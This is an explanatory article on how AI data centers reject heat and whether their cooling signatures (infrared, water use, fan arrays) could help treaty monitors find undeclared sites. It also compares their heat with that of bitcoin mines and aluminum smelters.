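# Heat rejection and cooling signatures of concealed AI data centers

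## Why must a data center shed its power as heat, and why do treaty monitors care?

Heat rejection is the movement of heat out of a facility into the surrounding air, water or ground. Every data center, a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers, depends on it because the computers turn practically all of their electricity into heat and stop working if the heat stays. The largest data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) now reject as much heat as a big power station produces in electricity. Heat on this scale interests people who draft international agreements on AI, because an agreement that limits computing needs some way to find undeclared data centers, those that a state had to report but did not. Waste heat is one possible sign of such a site.

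### Where the electricity goes

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch pushes a little charge through a resistance and warms it. When the calculation ends, the chip has lifted nothing and formed no new compound. A crane leaves some of its energy in the raised load, and a charger leaves some in the battery, but a processor has nowhere comparable to put it. By conservation of energy, what went in as electricity comes out as heat. The rest of the building behaves the same way: friction brings the air from the fans and the water from the pumps to rest, and transformers simply get warm. The balance is

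electrical power in = heat out + rate at which the site stores energy

and the last term stays close to zero over any stretch longer than minutes.

Light and stored information hold too little energy to change this accounting. Data leaves a site as light in optical fibers. On the generous assumption that 10,000 fibers cross the fence and each carries 10 milliwatts, the light carries away 100 watts, or one part in two million of the power drawn by a 200-megawatt (MW) site. Light that stays inside the building ends at a receiver and warms it. The memory of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each, holds about 6.4 × 10^16 bits. Each memory cell stores its bit as a charge with roughly 10^-14 joules of energy, so all the bits together hold about 640 joules, which the same site consumes in about three millionths of a second.

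A data center also cannot store its heat for long. A current Nvidia cabinet with 72 AI chips has a rack density (the power that one server cabinet draws) of over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an introduction from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. If that cabinet contains a tonne and a half of metal, it warms by roughly 9 °C a minute once the cooling stops. Storing the heat in water would help only briefly, because one hour's heat from a 200 MW site would warm about 17,000 cubic meters of water (seven Olympic swimming pools) by 10 °C.

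Heat leaves a data center at nearly the rate at which power arrives, as either sensible or latent heat. Sensible heat raises the temperature of whatever absorbs it; warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes 4.2 kilojoules. Latent heat evaporates water without raising its temperature, which takes about 2,400 kilojoules per kilogram. Evaporation can cool water no lower than the air's wet-bulb temperature, which is near 22 °C when the air is at 35 °C and 30% relative humidity. This complicates thermal imaging, because a plant that evaporates water can release much of its heat through surfaces cooler than the surrounding air. The split between sensible and latent heat depends on the site's cooling equipment.

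### From chips to megawatts

IT power is the electrical power that a data center's computing equipment alone draws. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole facility's energy use divided by the computing equipment's energy use, normally over a year. Peak PUE is the same ratio for power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centers in 2025 and 1.44 for an industry sample of sites of 30 MW or more. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere, because cooling draws the most power on hot days.

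An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI sets it at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

An estimate of the power needed to run 100,000 actual H100s starts with Nvidia's rating of 700 watts per chip. Servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and fans, so Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82, a factor from Nvidia's server specifications. Switches and management computers between the servers add another 14%. The last addition is for cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

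| Level | Factor | Power at full load |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | – | 70 MW |
| Complete servers | 1.82 | 127 MW |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 1.14 | 145 MW |
| Whole facility, large cloud company | 1.2 | 174 MW |
| Whole facility, other operator | 1.4 | 203 MW |

All of the 174 to 203 MW becomes heat, including the share that runs the cooling. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, which would reduce the example's heat output to roughly 105 to 160 MW. Better engineering lowers only the overhead, so even with a PUE of 1.0, the facility would still reject 145 MW at full load.

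The AI chips' share of the load depends on the hardware. For Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the facility. The combined multiplier is 2.44, so the chips account for about 41% of the load. The combined multiplier for the H100 above is 2.9.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing, though, and the heat produced per unit varies a lot. Epoch AI's site estimates imply about 84 MW of IT power per 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's Ascend chips and gets an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW. That is 210 MW per 100,000, or two and a half times as much heat for the same computing. A state without access to the most efficient chips would presumably have more heat to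 get rid of. A monitor who knows only how much heat a site produces cannot estimate its computing without guessing about its chips.

### How large the sites are now

Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, with 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, it would reject about 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of heat at full load. The next largest are Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW of IT power, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, at 824 MW. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of 15.7 GW and a total facility power of 20.4 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

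These figures change quickly and have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, still ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. It also states that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. The largest site on its list of planned capacity, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

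According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 set the world record in September 2024 with the same capacity as the 100,000-chip example, and the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled only every ten months. A given amount of AI capacity therefore produces less heat each year.

### Why someone has to look for undeclared sites

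Most proposals for an AI agreement limit or register computing, because chips are easier to count than ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the strictest agreements. Its draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

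Some arithmetic shows why the last number is so low. At half of peak speed, which the draft assumes for its cost estimates, 10,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, 1,000 in 12 days, and 16 in two years. Sixteen H100s with their share of the networking draw around 23 kilowatts, which is too little to stand out from the heating and air conditioning of any office block. Scher and colleagues do not expect to find such clusters by their heat. Their draft combines supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

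Remote detection works only for much larger facilities. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden capacity is the first task to become intractable as the permitted amount of computing shrinks. Citing earlier work, they say that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, which they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. The 10 MW figure looks optimistic given Epoch AI's experience. Its researchers search satellite images, permits and news for sites whose owners mostly aren't hiding them, and they say they miss many below 100 MW. They estimate that their database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts, so they may be able to find more, but Epoch AI's results show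 that sites large enough to detect can still be missed.

Some existing AI chips could also be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Of the remainder, 1.12 million belong to owners in China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown ones. If a future agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, the search for hidden sites would matter mainly at the start, when monitors would have to find these existing chips. Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calls detecting such "dark compute" a critical challenge for agreements of this kind.

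### What the proposals claim for heat

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include satellite surveillance, a category in which they combine visual and infrared imaging. Infrared here means thermal infrared, the radiation that surfaces emit because of their temperature, at wavelengths of about 3 to 5 and 8 to 14 micrometers.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes the most confident claim. It calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because computing hardware gives off heat that is "difficult to mask", and suggests that it could reveal large sites even behind visual concealment. For the heat signature, it cites a review of waste-heat recovery in data centers by Yuan and colleagues. That review supports the claim that data centers give off plenty of heat, but offers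 little evidence about whether a sensor several hundred kilometers up can detect it. Wasil and colleagues themselves list underground construction and pumping heat into a large body of water as ways around remote sensing.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate infrared satellites "High" for feasibility and expect that states could start using them for verification in less than a year. A "High" rating means only that they know of no major technological hurdle, assuming political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They describe their ratings as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. The only earlier work they list for infrared satellites is the paper by Wasil and colleagues, so the two endorsements are not independent.

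Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for a steady temperature. A working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day because its chips and cooling run constantly, while an ordinary building warms and cools. This is a sensible guess, but sun, wind and air temperature change the surface temperature of a cooling unit even when its load is constant, and many factories also run around the clock. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about visual imagery. They think it unlikely that satellite information can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and they expect some trouble distinguishing data centers from other industrial buildings, though the cooling equipment may help. For hidden sites, they would rather track the chips than search for the buildings.

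Other proposals are more modest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that satellite or aerial images, including infrared, could help identify hidden data centers, especially alongside inspections of suspect sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise treats imagery as one method among several.

These are all proposals, and none of their claims about infrared rests on a trial in which analysts searched thermal images for data centers whose locations they did not know and counted their hits and misses. The method can work only if a thermal camera can detect the heat. Abilene's site covers about 3.5 square kilometers. If its heat at full load were spread evenly over that area, it would come to around 300 watts per square meter, roughly a third of strong midday sunshine. The heat actually leaves from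 rows of equipment that cover a small part of the site, which makes it easier to detect. But most of it leaves in moving air and water vapor, and a thermal camera registers mainly the surfaces below.

An observer must also work out whether the heat comes from AI computing. A site that rejects 200 MW of heat might train language models, host email and video, mine bitcoin or make aluminum, and only the first would concern an AI agreement.

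## How does the heat leave the building, and how much air or water does it take?

Heat leaves a data center through a chain of fluids, each cooler than the last, ending in the outdoor air or a body of water. The equipment at the end of the chain largely determines how much air, water and electricity the cooling uses. It also stands outdoors, where an observer can photograph it.

### From the chip to the outdoor equipment

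In direct liquid cooling, a liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and picks up their heat. According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, a company article from June 2026, the coolant in its Rubin servers is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol. It enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. Pumps send it to a coolant distribution unit, a heat exchanger that passes the heat to a separate loop of facility water. The facility water carries the heat to the outdoor equipment, cools there and returns.

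Older servers rely on air, which fans blow over the chips. An air handler (a fan with a water-filled coil) then moves the heat from the air into the facility water. Many AI sites use both air and liquid cooling. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that air still cools about 20% or more of the load in liquid-cooled AI racks. Rubin servers have no fans, but the model campus in Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* still includes air handlers for other equipment.

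Heat flows only from warm to cool, so each transfer needs a temperature gap, often about 5 °C. When the weather is too warm to cool the facility water enough, the operator must run a chiller, a refrigeration machine whose compressor raises the heat above the outdoor temperature. Engineers call operation without compressors "free cooling", although the fans and pumps still use electricity.

### How much air or water 100 MW takes

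Consider a site that has to get rid of 100 MW of heat. The air or water that carries it away must flow at a rate of

mass flow = heat ÷ (specific heat × temperature rise)

where the specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by 1 °C. For air this is about 1.005 kilojoules, and a cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms. If the air warms by 10 °C, the site needs 9,950 kilograms of it a second, or about 8,300 cubic meters. That is more than three Olympic swimming pools of air every second.

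Water carries the same heat with a flow of 2.4 cubic meters a second. Nvidia's reference design specifies a similar flow of at least 1.5 liters of coolant a minute per kilowatt, or 2.5 cubic meters a second for 100 MW.

Evaporation needs far less water. Near 30 °C, each kilogram of water absorbs 2,430 kilojoules as it evaporates, so removing 100 MW of heat takes about 41 kilograms a second, or roughly 3,600 cubic meters a day.

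The table compares six outlets on a day with 35 °C air and a wet-bulb temperature of 22 °C. The tower's fan area comes from a real building. The other areas are rough estimates, which assume that air warms by 10 °C, leaves fans at 8 meters a second and enters wall openings at 2.5 meters a second.

| Outlet | Coldest supply to the building | Water per day for 100 MW | Openings for air, per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
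| Cooling tower | about 27 °C | 3,600 m³ evaporated, about 1,200 m³ drained | 1.6 m² |
| Dry cooler | about 40 °C | none | 10 m² |
| Air-cooled chiller | 17 °C or colder | none | 13 m² |
| Evaporatively assisted cooler | about 30 °C | none when dry, about 3,600 m³ evaporated when wet | 10 m² |
| Outside air | 35 °C, or about 25 °C with wet pads | none when dry, about 3,600 m³ evaporated when wet | 33 m² in the walls |
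| Once-through water | a few degrees above the source | 206,000 m³ drawn and returned | none |

The equipment covers several times more ground than its fan openings because it also needs room for coils, pipes and fresh air intake.

### Cooling towers and the water they drain

A cooling tower cools water by evaporating part of it into moving air. In an open tower, warm water falls as spray while a fan pulls air up through it. A closed-circuit tower keeps the coolant inside pipes and sprays separate water over them. Neither kind cools all the way to the wet-bulb limit. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulates cooling plants in 57 cities and assumes that water leaves the tower 5 °C above the wet-bulb temperature when chillers run.

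Towers are compact because warm, humid air carries several times as much heat per kilogram as air that has only warmed by 10 °C. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 MW. The fan openings total about 333 square meters, or the 1.6 square meters per megawatt shown in the table.

Evaporation removes pure water and leaves the dissolved minerals behind. The US Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10* explains that these minerals would eventually form scale and corrode the system, so the operator drains some of the concentrated water (blowdown) and replaces it with fresh water (make-up). The "cycles of concentration", C, are the ratio of the mineral content of the blowdown to that of the make-up.

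In a steady state, as much mineral leaves as enters, so make-up = C × drained water. Make-up also has to equal evaporation plus drained water, if one ignores the mist that escapes with the air (about 20 cubic meters a day for 100 MW, at Zhang and colleagues' loss rate of 0.01% of the circulating water). Combining the two gives

drained water = evaporation ÷ (C − 1)

make-up = evaporation × C ÷ (C − 1)

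| Cycles of concentration | Drained, m³ a day | Make-up, m³ a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,320 |
| 9 | 450 | 4,050 |

According to the Department of Energy, many towers run at two to four cycles, and six or more may be possible. Data center records fit the two-to-four range. Han and colleagues find that data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, which implies four cycles. They also describe a site under construction with daily allocations of 8 million gallons of water (30,000 cubic meters) and 4 million gallons of wastewater. If the flows match those allocations, the site would run at two cycles. The drained water usually goes to the municipal sewer. It is saltier than the supply and contains the chemicals that operators add to control scale, corrosion and algae.

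The figure of 3,600 cubic meters a day assumes that evaporation removes all of the heat and no more, but real towers can use less water or more. In cool weather, the air absorbs much of the heat by warming, and below freezing, operators typically turn off the spray in closed-circuit towers. In a hot desert, the air arrives warmer than the water, so the tower has to cool the air as well. Where chillers run, their compressors add heat. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, annual water use ranged from 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, depending on climate and coolant temperature. At those rates, a site with a steady 100 MW of IT power would use about 900 to 6,300 cubic meters a day on average.

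From above, cooling towers appear as clusters of large round fans. The chillers they often serve are usually indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The towers' fans and falling water make noise, and their moist exhaust can form a white plume when it meets cold air and condenses. On a hot, dry day, when evaporation is greatest, the plume may be invisible.

### Dry coolers, chillers and outside air

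A dry cooler is a fan-blown radiator that passes heat from a liquid to the air without evaporating water. It cannot cool the liquid below the temperature of the outdoor air. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the liquid can be cooled to 5 °C above the outdoor temperature, so supplying 45 °C coolant requires air no warmer than 40 °C.

Dry cooling uses electricity to run fans and pumps. In theory, fan power rises with the cube of the airflow, so halving the airflow cuts the power to an eighth. Zhang and colleagues use an exponent of 1.5, taken from operating data, which cuts it to about a third. Both figures favor running many fans at low speed, which is also quieter. The fans produce a stream of warm air and a hum, but there is no vapor plume or drained water.

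An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine that cools a water loop and releases the heat into outdoor air. It can make water much colder than its surroundings, but the electricity its compressor uses also becomes heat that must be removed. If a chiller removes four units of heat per unit of electricity, removing 100 MW of heat takes 25 MW of power, and the fans have to carry away 125 MW. It looks like a long box with a grid of small fans on top. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each chiller. Dry coolers look much the same from above, but chillers also make compressor noise.

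An evaporatively assisted cooler is a dry cooler with wet pads or a spray in front of its air intake. Pads that close 80% of the gap between air temperature and wet-bulb temperature bring 35 °C air down to about 25 °C, which can then cool the coolant to 30 °C. To cool 9,950 kilograms of air a second by 10 °C, the pads evaporate about 41 kilograms of water a second. While the pads are wet, the cooler therefore uses as much water as a cooling tower would.

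The saving comes from staying dry for the rest of the year. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the outdoor temperature at which a closed-circuit tower turns on its spray. Median water use was 1.21 liters per kilowatt-hour when the spray started at 1 °C, 0.37 when it started at 20 °C and 0.03 when it started at 30 °C.

In outside-air cooling, fans draw in outdoor air, filter it, and push it through the server halls and back out. This needs no radiator or coolant loop, but all 8,300 cubic meters of air per second must pass through the building. The air entering the halls can't be cooler than the air outside unless wet pads cool it first. Outside-air cooling therefore suits ordinary servers better than dense AI racks. Nvidia says that at 120 kilowatts per rack, the air would have to be below freezing or move at close to gale speed.

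The air openings can be in the walls, where a satellite looking straight down would miss them. Epoch AI reports that standard Amazon buildings have no obvious outdoor fans but can still house tens of thousands of AI chips. It does not attribute the lack of obvious fans to outside-air cooling, and it expects the design to become less viable as power densities rise.

### Once-through water

Once-through cooling draws water from a river, lake or sea, warms it and returns it. Removing 100 MW of heat with a 10 °C rise takes 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, or 206,000 cubic meters a day. That is 57 times the amount a cooling tower would evaporate, although nearly all of it goes back. If the operator is allowed to warm the water by only 5 °C, the flow doubles.

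The process uses little electricity. Lifting 2.4 cubic meters of water a second by 10 meters takes about 0.3 MW if the pump is 75% efficient. The coolant can get within a few degrees of the source water, which is often cooler than the air in summer. The method eliminates the fans, the plume and most of the noise, leaving an intake, a pump house, an outfall and a patch of warm water outdoors. Masanet calls it currently less common and cites seawater-cooled data centers on land, as well as floating and underwater ones. Whether such a discharge could go unnoticed depends on how the warm water mixes.

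### Trading water for electricity

Evaporating water lets a site run its compressors less in hot weather, which saves electricity. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) models a large site where replacing water-cooled chillers with air-cooled ones cut annual on-site water use from 6.45 to 0.21 million cubic meters but raised annual electricity use from 3.08 to 4.06 terawatt-hours, an average increase of 112 MW. The power stations that supply the site used more water, but total water use still fell from 10.9 to 6.1 million cubic meters. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) likewise describes dry cooling as most attractive when the PUE stays at or below about 1.5.

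Companies tend to give generous estimates of how much electricity evaporative cooling saves. Han and colleagues cite industry statements that water-cooled data centers use 25–35% less electricity than air-cooled ones. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives the same range for peak cooling power alone, which is more believable for an efficient site. At a peak PUE of 1.4, everything except the computing takes only 29% of the power, so changing the cooling could not cut the total by 35%. The difference was smaller between two Nevada sites with the same owner, where the site that mostly avoids evaporation had an annual PUE 6.4–10.2% higher than the one that relies on it.

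The benefit of evaporation depends on how far the wet-bulb temperature is below the air temperature. Desert air at 40 °C and 15% humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 21 °C. A tower that cools water to within 5 °C of the wet-bulb temperature can supply it at 26 °C there, while a dry cooler that cools water to within 5 °C of the air temperature can supply it only at 45 °C. In tropical air at 32 °C and 75% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 28 °C, and the tower's advantage shrinks to 4 °C. Evaporation therefore helps most in dry places, which often have little water to spare.

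In cool climates a site may need neither evaporation nor compressors for most of the year. Water use varies widely with location and design. In Han and colleagues' figures for 12 American operators in 2024, it ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 liters per kilowatt-hour. Two large cloud companies had almost the same PUE (1.08 and 1.09), but one used eight times as much water as the other.

Annual averages also understate peak demand, because data centers often use six times as much water on their peak day as on an average one, and sometimes more than ten times. According to Han and colleagues, a site with 100 MW of IT power and evaporative cooling generally needs a peak allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day (1,900 to 9,500 cubic meters), and possibly more than 5 million gallons (19,000 cubic meters) in hot climates. Cooling towers running at two cycles of concentration should need only about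 10,000 cubic meters a day to reject 140 MW of heat, so an allocation of 19,000 must include a reserve or serve equipment that uses more water. Such an allocation is therefore a poor guide to how much heat the site rejects.

### What warmer coolant changes

Data centers need chillers mainly because servers have needed cooling air or water that is colder than summer air. If the chips tolerate warmer coolant, outdoor air can cool it without a chiller for more of the year. The American engineering society ASHRAE classifies liquid-cooled equipment by the warmest facility water it accepts. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) uses ASHRAE's 17 °C class to represent conventional chilled-water designs and its 45 °C class to represent warm-water designs.

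Zhang and colleagues calculated how warm the coolant must be for a site in any climate zone to run without chillers at least 99.5% of the time. They found that 33 °C was enough with evaporative cooling, while dry coolers required 49 °C. At 45 °C, dry coolers met the same standard on 77% of the world's land area. These results are based on typical weather years, but an operator also has to keep the chips running through a record heat wave.

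The outdoor air limit also depends on where in the cooling chain the 45 °C applies. Masanet's limit of 40 °C allows for only one temperature gap of 5 °C, but Nvidia mentions a coolant distribution unit that adds another 5 °C. If the coolant must enter the chips at 45 °C and both gaps count, the outdoor air can be no warmer than 35 °C, which many cities exceed in summer.

Nvidia says that in favorable climates its 45 °C design cuts water use from about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year, for conventional cooling towers, to nearly zero. The cooling-tower figure is realistic. It equals about 1.1 liters per kilowatt-hour, close to the median in Zhang and colleagues' simulations. Nvidia's director of data center cooling says there is still "maybe 1% of the year when we might need chillers in some climates." The company's reference campus, with about 250 MW of computing, has chillers in two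 utility buildings and rows of dry coolers at both ends to reject the heat. The campus evaporates no water and discharges no blowdown. An observer overhead would see the dry coolers but could not tell whether the chillers were running.

Chips use more electricity with warm coolant, because hot transistors leak more current. Zhang and colleagues derive an increase of about 0.28% per °C from tests on one server. At that rate, raising the coolant from 30 to 45 °C would add about 4 MW to a 100 MW computing load. The PUE would still improve, since the extra power counts as computing. In their model with evaporative cooling, total energy use was lowest at a coolant temperature of 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. Operators who want to save energy therefore have a reason to keep the coolant below 45 °C whenever the weather allows.

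Hotter liquid also reduces the airflow the outdoor coolers need. Air at 15 °C cooling a liquid that arrives at 55 °C could warm by 30 °C instead of 10 °C, so removing 100 MW of heat would take about 2,800 cubic meters of air a second. The fans can turn slowly or stop for much of the year, and the air leaving them is hotter. The site still needs enough coolers for its hottest hours, when the air can warm much less, so the rows of fans remain long.

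Dry coolers nearly eliminate a site's water use. Masanet estimates that filling a chilled-water loop for 100 MW of computing takes about 0.5 to 1.5 million liters, which a cooling tower would evaporate in ten hours or less. Once the loop is full, the site needs only small top-ups, an occasional flush and water for its staff and humidifiers, so its water bill would no longer distinguish it from a warehouse.

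Many new sites will still evaporate water. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* offers 1 MW cooling towers for the generation of racks that Nvidia wants to cool without them. A site can also combine wet and dry cooling. In a two-year trial at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, adding a dry cooler cut water use from 1.27 to 0.70 liters per kilowatt-hour. Operators often advertise "closed-loop" cooling, but Masanet warns that such systems can still use water, because an indoor closed loop can pass its heat to an evaporative cooler outside. The site with the 8-million-gallon allocation has this arrangement. Its owner describes a closed loop that recirculates the same water, but has reserved the 8 million gallons a day for evaporation on the hottest days.

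## How does the heat of an AI cluster differ from that of a bitcoin mine or an aluminum smelter?

An AI cluster and a bitcoin mine that draw the same electrical power reject the same amount of heat. An aluminum smelter rejects a little over half as much, because the rest of its electricity is stored as chemical energy in the metal. The smelter is by far the hottest of the three, yet it needs the least cooling equipment, since heat passes readily from a very hot surface into the air. Computer chips run much closer to the outdoor temperature, so operators have to move a lot of air or water to cool them.

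### AI clusters concentrate their heat

A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, based on Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.82, and a rack of four such servers draws about 41. TechSpot puts high-end AI racks at 40 to 60 kilowatts and typical racks at 7 to 20. Supermicro lists 125 to 135 kilowatts for a rack with 72 of the newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia rates its latest-generation rack, which has 72 Rubin chips, at up to 227 kilowatts.

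Nvidia's Kyber, a denser cabinet with 576 chips, is expected by 2027, according to Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level*. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* gives the upper limit on Nvidia's roadmap as 600 kilowatts per cabinet, but Introl is a vendor, so its figure is less certain than the others.

The next table shows how fast air would have to flow through the front of a cabinet 0.6 meters wide and 2.2 meters high if the air warmed by 15 °C as it passed through.

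| Cabinet | Rack density | Air speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 10 kW | 0.4 m/s |
| Four H100 servers | 41 kW | 1.7 m/s |
| 72 Blackwell chips | 130 kW | 5.4 m/s |
| 72 Rubin chips | 227 kW | 9.4 m/s |
| Kyber | 600 kW | 25 m/s |

The last speed is that of a storm wind. Inside a real cabinet the servers block much of the opening, so the air has to move even faster. In theory, fan power rises with the cube of airflow, so a Blackwell cabinet would need about 30 times the fan power of an H100 cabinet to remove three times the heat. Water can carry away the 130 kilowatts with a far smaller flow, three liters a second through a pipe about five centimeters wide.

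This is why AI operators have moved to direct liquid cooling, which ASHRAE now calls the industry standard for AI. The change has come in steps. Lenovo's version of a later Blackwell cabinet still releases 18 kilowatts of heat into air and 118 into liquid, whereas the Rubin servers have no fans.

These racks accept warmer coolant, which also reduces the need for outdoor chillers, though the reduction depends on the climate. Nvidia expects a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year, plus chillers in the worst heat.

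Cabinets give off less heat than their power ratings suggest. Nvidia says its rating is for planning and does not predict actual consumption. It also says a 100 MW site can run 40,000 Rubin chips, which works out to 180 kilowatts for every 72 chips, well below the cabinet's rating of 227 kilowatts. According to Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, a Blackwell cabinet contains eight power shelves of 33 kilowatts each, which together could supply about twice what the cabinet draws.

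Rack density is also hard to judge from outside. A Blackwell cabinet covers 0.64 square meters, according to Supermicro's dimensions, so it produces about 200 kilowatts per square meter, but the aisles, pipes and electrical rooms around it lower the building's average. The Energy Mag's *Riot Expands AMD Deal to 50 MW* (2026) describes the mining company Riot Platforms' design for a liquid-cooled building, which has a density of just over 1,000 watts per square foot, or about 11 kilowatts per square meter. Riot had raised the capacity of this standard building from 112 to 168 MW, so a hall's size doesn't reliably indicate how much heat it produces.

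### Bitcoin mines tolerate hot air and outages

A bitcoin mine is a building or yard full of computers that repeat one simple calculation to try to earn new coins. Each machine is about the size of a shoebox, and a current one draws roughly 3.5 kilowatts. The machines hardly depend on one another, so if some stop, the owner loses income but no work in progress. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, says that miners treat the hardware as disposable and that electricity makes up almost all of their operating costs. Miners therefore have little reason to spend money or use power for elaborate cooling.

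In an air-cooled mine, outdoor air enters through one wall, passes through the machines and leaves through fans in the opposite wall or the roof. Some mines do the same in shipping containers. Bitdeer, a mining company, describes semi-open buildings with huge fans, where the machines are exposed to dust, humidity and the changing seasons. Mining machines typically accept intake air of up to about 40 °C, so these sites do without chillers. Their PUE can be close to 1, partly because the power for fans inside servers normally counts as computing power, as SemiAnalysis points out.

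Backup equipment is just as sparse. The Uptime Institute says many mines have no batteries, generators or fuel, and some keep machines outdoors with little more than rain cover. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Data centers used for bitcoin mining* compares mines to the lowest of four reliability levels in an industry standard, a level with little or no spare cooling. AI data centers, by contrast, often install generators with 1.2 to 2 times the power of their computing equipment, according to Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI*.

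Some mines instead use immersion cooling, in which the machines sit in tanks of non-conductive liquid. Pumps send the warm liquid through a heat exchanger, and a second loop carries the heat to dry coolers or cooling towers outside. Riot Platforms' *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report, says that immersion removes heat more efficiently, takes up less space and makes less noise, although the tanks and pumps use extra power. Riot has built 400 MW of immersion-cooled mining at Corsicana, Texas. Manufacturers also sell mining machines with water-cooled plates, much like those in AI servers. Both kinds of mine can have the same rows of outdoor coolers as an AI data center.

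### Smelters need some of their heat

A smelter makes aluminum in electrolysis cells, which are large steel boxes lined with carbon. Each cell holds a bath of molten salt at about 960 °C with aluminum oxide dissolved in it. An electric current splits the oxide, and liquid aluminum sinks to the bottom. The oxygen combines with carbon blocks that hang in the bath and leaves as carbon dioxide. The current also heats the bath, which keeps the salt molten.

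The split between metal and heat follows from the cell's voltage. Consider a cell that carries 240,000 amperes at 4.0 volts and uses 94% of the current to make metal. It draws 960 kilowatts and produces 76 kilograms of aluminum an hour, so each kilogram takes

960 kW ÷ 76 kg per hour ≈ 12.7 kWh

The smelting reaction stores 45% of the electricity in the aluminum, or about 5.7 kWh per kilogram after subtracting the energy that the carbon contributes. The other 55% becomes heat, including the heat that the metal and gas carry out of the cell and the roughly 5% of the electricity that conductors outside the cell lose.

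The operator cannot simply insulate the cell to save this heat, because the walls have to lose heat to keep a layer of frozen salt solid along the inside. Without that layer, the molten salt would corrode the walls. In the example, 38% of the cell's heat loss is through the sidewalls. The outside of the steel shell can exceed 300 °C, hot enough to warm the hall's air without a radiator or pump. The warm air rises and leaves through vents along the roof. Hoods over the cells collect the fumes, and ducts carry them, usually at 100 to 150 °C, to a gas-cleaning plant.

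### The same 300 MW at each site

If each site draws a steady 300 MW, an AI data center with a peak PUE of 1.2 has 250 MW for computing. Nvidia specifies 1.2 MW for a group of eight Blackwell cabinets, so the site could run about 1,670 cabinets with 120,000 chips in total. All 300 MW leaves as heat. Dry coolers that warm the air by 10 °C would need 24,900 cubic meters of air a second and about 3,000 square meters of fan openings. Cooling towers would need about 480 square meters of fan openings, but they would evaporate up to 10,800 cubic meters of water a day.

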